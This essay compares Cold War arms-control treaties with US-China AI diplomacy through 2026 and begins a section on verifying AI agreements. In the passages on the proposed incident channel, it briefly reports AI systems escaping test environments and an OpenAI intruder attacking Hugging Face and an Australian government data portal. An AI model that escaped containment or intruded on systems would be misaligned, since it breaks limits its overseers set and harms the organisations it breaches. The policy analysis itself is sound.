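By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, and both were developing defences against them. President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to discuss limits when they met in June 1967. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

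Neither agreement provided for inspections. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains. Satellites were already photographing missile sites, so the agreements only had to protect an existing means of verification. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide things from them deliberately, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reprints a State Department account. Under the treaty text, the second promise did not require either country to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it. A joint commission met in private to discuss suspected violations.

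The agreements could limit only what each side could check. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines, but the photographs do not show how many warheads a missile carries. The Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers, and both countries added thousands of warheads without exceeding the limits by putting several on each missile. Governments negotiating over AI could make the same mistake. Data centres are easy to see from above, but an agreement that counted them would not limit what developers trained inside.

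Critics at the time thought the Soviet Union was cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written as the two countries negotiated a second agreement, cites allegations that Moscow had stretched the terms to their limit, and perhaps beyond. It also reports signs that the Soviets were developing ways to hamper American monitoring. Many of these disputes arose from unclear wording. The clearest breach was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to take the radar down.

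The satellites did find the radar, but only after several years of construction, and the diplomacy took another six. The delay mattered little because the radar could not be used until it was finished. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model could finish in months and use the model immediately.

The ABM Treaty also ended despite good verification. President George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence that the treaty prohibited. Burr (2001) notes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that after the attacks of 11 September, the Bush administration postponed some tests to keep Russia's cooperation but remained determined to remove the treaty's strict limits. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and lawfully withdrew in June 2002.

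### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and easy to hide and carried three warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes the "dual-track" strategy that NATO adopted in response in 1979. The United States would negotiate limits on these missiles and, unless the talks succeeded, place 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from December 1983. The Soviet Union at first refused to talk unless NATO dropped the deployment plan, but gave way in 1980. Formal negotiations began in late 1981, when President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles.

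The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived, and talks resumed only in March 1985. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty close to Reagan's original proposal but covering shorter-range missiles too. Supporters of the dual-track strategy argue that Moscow made a deal only once NATO had missiles of its own to trade. However, Gorbachev came to power the same month talks resumed, and he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. The two explanations are hard to separate because NATO's deployment and Gorbachev's rise to power both came before the deal.

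The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, which made it easier to check than a limit would have been, since a single missile was proof of a breach. It also brought inspectors into both countries on a scale that Khrushchev would never have accepted. In the first 90 days they visited every declared site, 31 in the United States and 133 in the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, and fewer in later years. Inspectors also watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Over 13 years, the United States made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540.

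The factory at Votkinsk in Russia posed a problem similar to that of an AI data centre. It had assembled SS-20s, which the treaty banned, and went on making a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to stay at the gate all year and check what came out, and gave the Soviets the same right at a plant in Utah. Large missiles leave a factory on lorries or trains, so the inspectors could do much of this work without touring the production lines. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could not see a model leave, because it travels as a file over a cable.

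The number of inspections each country would tolerate had changed greatly since 1963, and technology does not explain most of the change. Gorbachev valued secrecy less than Khrushchev had. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, how much openness a government can bear depends partly on who governs, so American negotiators should not assume that China's present attitude to inspections is permanent.

The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but its ban on the missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe broke the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019 with NATO's support. Nobody can know whether continued inspections would have caught the missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building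 many missiles of the banned types. A two-party ban on frontier AI models would be open to the same objection if developers in a third country caught up.

### New START and what followed

Negotiators needed only about a year to agree on New START, partly because it replaced an expiring treaty from 1991. They already had definitions, inspection procedures and officials who knew how to use them. New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Each side checked the other's compliance through satellites, regular exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year.

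The treaty's checks broke down while its limits were still in force. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. President Putin said he could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). He still promised to keep within the limits. For the last three years of the treaty, each country had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's word.

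In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never replied formally, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two largest nuclear arsenals then had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported that Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was being "grossly violated". He wanted a better treaty that would include China.

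The disagreement over China has blocked progress since then. China has increased its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but Beijing refuses to negotiate reductions because the United States and Russia have far more. Russia wants any new deal to count British and French weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day. Seven months later, a Kremlin spokesman was still saying that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists says funding cuts have left the United States with fewer officials able to negotiate or carry out a new treaty.

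On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the text gives no timetable and does not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

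The sentence about nuclear war comes from a November 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to create the conditions for the INF Treaty and the 1991 cuts. It may have helped, but American and Soviet delegations had already been negotiating for eight months and had proposed numbers to work from. The three leaders in Shenzhen had no such talks under way. A joint statement on AI safety would be more promising if leaders issued it while officials were already working on the text of an agreement.

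### A ban without inspections

In biology, as in AI, dangerous work can look much like legitimate research, takes little space and often goes on in private companies. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban them, and in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents except in types and quantities that have a peaceful purpose.

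The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these terms because the United States had already given up the weapons and believed it could deter a biological attack in other ways.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian research and drug production. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist,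 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, well past the limit of eight and a half years in the earlier example based on Fearon's model. The lack of inspections also fed suspicion in Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. Inspections would have let the United States show that it had no such programme.

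From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheater but would expose secrets of American biodefence and drug companies. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The administration's objections had some basis, because a laboratory can quickly hide evidence of a small project and even an honest company has valuable methods to protect, but the supporters also had a point. The talks collapsed, and the Convention still has no system of inspections.

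Verification was both a technical problem and a political choice. The strongest objection to the final text came from a democracy with large biotechnology companies. American AI developers would have similar commercial reasons to resist foreign inspectors.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The only agreement in this section between the United States and China alone concerned hacking. For years American officials had accused China of hacking companies to steal designs and business plans for its own industries. The Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014. In the summer of 2015, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A senior Chinese official, Meng Jianzhu, flew to Washington for several days of talks, and on 25 September Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government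 would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage.

It was a political commitment and did not cover ordinary espionage. The governments set up regular meetings of senior officials and a hotline for hacking cases, but no inspections. To check compliance, Washington relied on its own intelligence agencies and on private security companies that investigated break-ins.

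One of these companies, FireEye, published the best-known figures in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). The report examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. The number of networks these groups were actively breaking into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The promise therefore appears to have worked very well, even though it was unenforceable.

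However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. It listed possible causes including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his efforts to bring unauthorised hacking under central control, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and the American threat of sanctions. Better concealment might also explain some of the fall, since FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, and it thought the remaining attacks were more focused and skilful. Nor could it easily tell whether a theft had the purpose covered by the promise, because investigators may see a hacker copy an engine design without learning whether an aircraft company or an air force received it.

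In Washington's view, the improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies in a dozen countries, and several allies also condemned it. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which gave Beijing less reason to keep its word and Washington more reason to publicise breaches. The most favourable reading is that a credible threat of sanctions restrained China for a few years, and the agreement let it comply without losing face.

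The promise spread quickly. China gave Britain a similar commitment in October 2015, and G20 leaders adopted the principle in November. An AI understanding between Washington and Beijing could spread the same way, but G20 members would have no means of enforcing it.

### Did these agreements replace rules among allies?

The best precedent for a US-China agreement with wide effects is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, began sounding out allies about a ban on transferring nuclear weapons in December 1962. The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic, citing NATO, and particularly disliked an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several allied countries, including West Germany. The United States eventually shelved the plan. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank, and they filled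 it in in January 1968.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had failed for years to agree on inspecting each other, but they agreed fairly readily on inspecting these states because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Both were particularly worried about West Germany.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the countries that had them. Washington and Beijing might find a similar agreement attractive if it kept dangerous AI models away from terrorists, criminals and perhaps smaller states. But an AI treaty that mainly bound everyone else would leave out the developers that matter most, which are in the US and China.

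Other countries also asked for something in return, so the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. India considered the bargain discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Ryan's criticism of Amodei's coalition suggests that middle powers would have at least as strong an objection to AI rules that two governments wrote for them.

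The treaty did not replace the rules that American allies already had. Six Western European states had founded Euratom in 1957, with its own inspectors and the power to impose sanctions for misuse of nuclear material. Its members did not want international inspectors to displace that system. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the two inspectorates work side by side. Euratom is the closest nuclear counterpart to a coalition of democracies with binding rules, and the treaty the superpowers had agreed on came to rely partly on its work.

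The treaty also relied on alliances for enforcement. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan took steps towards nuclear weapons, although both had accepted the treaty or were about to. The United States stopped them by threatening their nuclear supplies, loans or security ties. The treaty had no penalty of its own, and it worked in these cases because the United States, which had helped write it, had other ways to put pressure on both countries. It has much less leverage of this kind over China.

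The INF Treaty depended on allies from the start. NATO's decision to deploy missiles gave the United States something to trade, and American negotiators consulted the alliance on their demands. The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, so five allied countries that hosted American missiles signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* reproduces that agreement. West Germany promised separately to scrap 72 older missiles of its own. Throughout the Cold War, the Western allies kept their joint controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, whatever treaties were in force.

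There are two partial exceptions. The first, the shelved NATO fleet, shows that a great power may give up an allied project to get an agreement with a rival. Europeans have reason to fear that Washington might trade away support for common AI rules in the same way. The second is the failed biological weapons protocol. Many democracies supported stronger verification and could in principle have adopted the text among themselves after the United States rejected it. They did not, because a system that left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry seemed hardly worth having. A coalition of democracies without the United States would face the same doubt about AI rules.

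None of these cases shows an agreement between rivals making allied rules unnecessary. This evidence is limited, though, because most of the allied arrangements concerned defence or supplies. Only Euratom resembles a law that lets inspectors into companies and penalises companies that break it.

### The talks that failed

A list of signed treaties overstates how often rivals reach agreement, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. A 1958 conference of experts on surprise attack in Geneva ended without a result. Talks on reducing armies in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without agreement. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but reached no deal because they disagreed about missile defence.

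These failures left records, but historians have little to study when governments never began to talk, and such cases may be the most common. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by starting with arms races and asking why so few ended in agreement. Their answer is less encouraging than the history of the treaties alone.

Undetected cheating also makes the record overstate compliance. Anyone who studied the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would have found little proof of a serious breach. The record can also understate restraint, because governments sometimes hold back without signing anything, which is hard to find in the archives. The eight agreements are not independent cases either. Seven involved the same two countries, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and several drew on the same officials and procedures. American and Chinese officials have no comparable experience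 of inspecting each other's weapons.

### How AI differs from missiles

Governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy, but private companies own most frontier models, so a government that wants to keep its promise must first control its companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that this is possible. It requires each member to make the banned conduct a crime under its own law, and it allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. But few chemical companies want to make nerve gas, whereas a more capable model is an AI developer's main product. Limiting that product would cost the developer far more than occasional inspections cost a chemical company.

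The method that worked best in the INF Treaty was having inspectors watch missiles being cut up or blown up, after which neither side had to worry about those missiles again. Copying undermines this method for AI models. A developer could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few disks, and the inspectors could not prove that no copy remained. An AI agreement would therefore have to apply earlier, while a model is in training or before its developer publishes it. Test bans are a better precedent here than disarmament treaties because they restrict an activity that a country must carry out to make progress.

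The other difficulty is that AI changes faster than missiles did. The INF Treaty could list missiles by name because a missile type stayed in service for decades. A list of AI models would be out of date before the Senate voted on it. The treaty also defined the banned missiles by range, so it covered types that nobody had built yet. An AI agreement could similarly use a capability or compute threshold, but better training methods would make any compute threshold less accurate each year, a problem the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold did not have.

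The fast negotiations followed long preparation. The ten days of talks in Moscow in 1963 came after eight years of technical argument, and New START reused the procedures of an older treaty. The 2015 hacking promise took weeks because the two governments did not try to agree on how to verify it. If Washington and Beijing wait for an AI disaster as alarming as the Cuban missile crisis before starting the technical work, they will probably be able to agree quickly on a hotline, but on little that needs verification.

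## Direct observation: US-China talks on AI since 2023

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI safety since November 2023, under two American presidents. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they had not agreed on any duty for developers.

### From Bletchley Park to Lima

Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union. The declaration was general; its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to study the risks together. On the second day, the United States, the EU and several allies, but not China, joined leading Western developers in a more practical statement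 on testing models before and after release.

Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI risks. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. In their summary, American officials called the discussion candid and constructive but mentioned concerns about China's misuse of AI. In theirs, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

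The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both by consensus, but neither is binding.

The most specific result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting, which left little room for later disputes over what the leaders had said. The commitment was shallow in Downs and colleagues' terms, because the United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 nuclear review and China had never announced plans to automate nuclear launches. It also left out AI systems that might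 give a leader a false warning of an attack, which are probably a more likely cause of accidental war than automated launches.

The Trump administration was initially less willing to sign anything. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Officials and newspapers have attributed at least seven results on AI to these meetings, but the evidence for them varies widely.

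| Reported result | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Matching texts from both governments, September | Agreed in writing |
| An incident channel | Matching texts from both governments, September | Agreed in writing, without terms |
| "Super intelligence" as the common name for AI | American text; the Chinese text uses "AI" | Written, from one side |
| Closer coordination to keep AI under human control | Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting | Written, from one side |
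| Human involvement in military decisions | Scott Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Oral, from one side |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press briefing, 20 November | Oral, from one side |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A press account of Trump's interview with NBC | Unconfirmed |

The Beijing visit, from 13 to 15 May, mainly laid the basis for later talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with a general promise to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, says the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the newly announced consultation channels would achieve. Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue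 on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the September summit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

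The White House published the written results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments announced, in almost the same words, a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording. The texts differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November" and Beijing "in November".

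The evidence from Shenzhen is weaker. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he also spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Automatic guns on warships already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. A rule covering every military decision would forbid this, whereas one covering only major operations would hardly affect it. VOA found no written statement that included the agreement, so nobody outside the talks can tell which version the leaders meant, or whether Xi would accept either.

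The reports of "minimum guardrails" come from Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi thought such guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is a weak source for a summit result, and the phrase remains unconfirmed without NBC's recording or transcript.

Trump's claim of an agreement on "joint guardrails" is better documented, because he made it at a televised White House briefing on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. China has not itself claimed an agreement. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in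 ties* (2026), attributes the idea to Trump and reports only that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards.

### How the dialogue and the incident channel would work

Bessent has given the fullest description of the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November that he had announced its launch. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and letting each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. The testing aim is close to the exchange of test methods that MacCarthy and Schonander proposed. However, China's public summary did not mention testing or human control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026),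 so those two aims may be American hopes for the agenda.

The channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what notice each side would have to give. A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something the U.S. was going to propose. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only that the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, a weaker commitment than the September texts' promise to establish one.

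How the two governments define an "incident" could determine whether they ever use the channel. If the definition required deaths or serious physical damage, the July attack on Hugging Face would not have counted. If it included every escape from a test environment, American companies alone would have had several to report in 2026. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents related to national security, so each government would have to judge whether an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies was serious enough to report to a rival.

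The deadline matters just as much. Suppose each government had to notify the other within 72 hours of a developer discovering an incident, the reporting time in New York's new law. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the intruder was its own, so the deadline would have been 23 July. But OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July, so Beijing could have read the news two days before an official message was due. To be useful in such a case, the channel would need a deadline of hours rather than days, or a duty to send a warning while the cause was still uncertain. Warning before the cause is known would produce more false alarms, and the two governments have not said who would receive a message at night or what that person should do with it.

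The American and Chinese armed forces have a more developed dialogue than the one on AI. Their officers meet under a 1998 agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes their latest meeting, from 18 to 20 November. The officers reviewed the year's compliance with written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI dialogue has no published rules to review and no public schedule beyond its next meeting.

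Even the military contacts have been unreliable when relations were worst. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail in the same way, because an incident serious enough to require it might also make one side unwilling to talk. A written duty to answer would reduce this risk but probably not remove it.

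Progress is slow on the military side too. The two armed forces were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had disclosed after the September summit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the delay partly to disagreements within the US administration.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes found no announced date on 17 November. UDN had reported talks for 27 November, but no confirmation that they went ahead had emerged by early December. The governments might count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said they would advance the dialogue there. If so, the first exchange after September was part of an hour-long leaders' meeting that also covered trade, farm exports and Iran.

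### What each government says it wants

Trump wants few rules and rejects global ones. On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The difference is a reason to be cautious about Trump's later accounts of what Xi had agreed to.

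In Shenzhen, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He announced the joint guardrails with Xi the next day. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules that other countries help write but accepts an arrangement between the two leading powers. His phrase for the guardrails, "the two of us", supports this reading, as does his view that only the United States and China matter in AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same distinction in September when he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of democracies that wants the United States as a member therefore faces an administration more comfortable dealing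 with Beijing alone than writing common rules with its allies.

Trump also sees AI as a contest. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November. Bessent argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration tightened its chip export controls, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

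China's public language is more cooperative. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In its summary of the Shenzhen talks, the ministry also asked for closer coordination on safety. But Chinese leaders have rejected the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown, The Free Press Journal reported. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in Washington, and a government asking for more chips is unlikely to volunteer to slow down. Some Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks, according to Asia Times. Both governments oppose a slowdown, so neither is backing an agreement to limit training.

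China is also building its own coalition. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, by Roytburg's count. Asia Times reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The two counts agree if Roytburg's includes China. Pakistan is a founding member of the organization, and no major Western democracy has joined.

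The organisation's declared aim is to share AI with developing countries so that they do not depend on a few American companies. Xi told the Shanghai conference that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and he offered to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. He later proposed a common open-source community and a shared cloud platform at a BRICS summit in New Delhi. Neither Roytburg nor Asia Times mentions safety tests or penalties for developers. In September, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not be used to deny technology to others.

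Beijing's organisation could weaken a coalition of democracies, because countries that get cheap Chinese models and technical help through it have less reason to adopt rules that would exclude those models. It could also extend the reach of a US-China agreement. The two governments would first have to agree on standards, but China might then persuade its partners to accept them.

### The record on the five tests

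| Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binds the developers that matter | Failed: neither government has turned the September agreement into a duty for companies |
| Covers the same risks | Failed: the dialogue may discuss all of them but regulates none |
| Detects breaches | Failed: neither side has to let the other check anything |
| Makes breaches costly | Barely: a government that stayed silent would risk embarrassment and lost trust |
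| Reaches third countries and lasts | Failed: two countries take part, and the agreement depends heavily on two leaders |

The incident channel could eventually help with detection, because it might bring in reports that the other government would not otherwise receive. However, it would still rely on the country with something to hide to report it.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing would not give third countries the right to be told about AI incidents that affect them. For example, it would not have given Australia the right to be told about OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian government data portal.

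The agreement also may not last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could abandon an informal understanding, just as Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

### A first step, or talk without obligation

Supporters of the talks can point to their speed in 2026, when only two months passed between the first reports of a planned dialogue and the matching texts of September. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups even though the summit produced no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold it back. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks frequent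 summits are worthwhile if they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The 1963 hotline also preceded harder agreements.

In September, Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that governments start with small prohibitions everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. The US and China have instead started with alerts, which are easier because an alert channel requires neither side to give anything up. This leaves the harder work of prohibitions and verification for later.

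Sceptics can reply that the two governments have already had three years to negotiate. At Bletchley they agreed that advanced AI was dangerous, in Lima that humans should control nuclear weapons, and in Shenzhen, if Bessent is right, that humans should take part in other military decisions. None of these agreements required an American or Chinese developer to change anything, which fits Fearon's prediction about governments that cannot monitor a serious agreement. The 2015 undertaking on commercial hacking was also informal, but it named the conduct that each side promised to stop.

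The sceptics are right about the agreements that exist today. The dialogue is less than three months old, and diplomats often need longer than that to agree on an agenda, so it is too early to say that it will fail. Better evidence of a first step would be a published definition of an incident, a named office on each side and a successful test of the line. These would be modest achievements that the governments could manage without solving the verification problem.

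The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Trade will also take up their time, because they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment is more likely to come from the leaders' own meeting than from the group.

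## Technical research: how an AI agreement could be checked

Nobody can yet check whether the United States and China are keeping to the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November, because neither government has given any details, as the US broadcaster NPR noted. Researchers have been studying how to check more specific promises. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres as soon as governments let them in. Showing what those chips compute without revealing a company's secrets is much harder, and engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices needed to do it.

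### What each promise would require

The two governments might promise that their developers will test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes several difficulties with checking such a promise. The developer might submit a different model from the one it releases. Either side might steal secrets during the test, such as the model itself or the tester's questions. The test might also fail to measure the danger. A verifier could catch a substitution by computing a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the released model. Anyone can make this comparison if the released model's weights are published.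 For a closed model, the verifier would need proof of which file the developer's servers are running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between computing that a developer declares and computing that it hides. To check a limit on training compute, the verifier has to confirm that the declared work was what the developer claimed, and rule out both secret work in known data centres and the existence of secret data centres.

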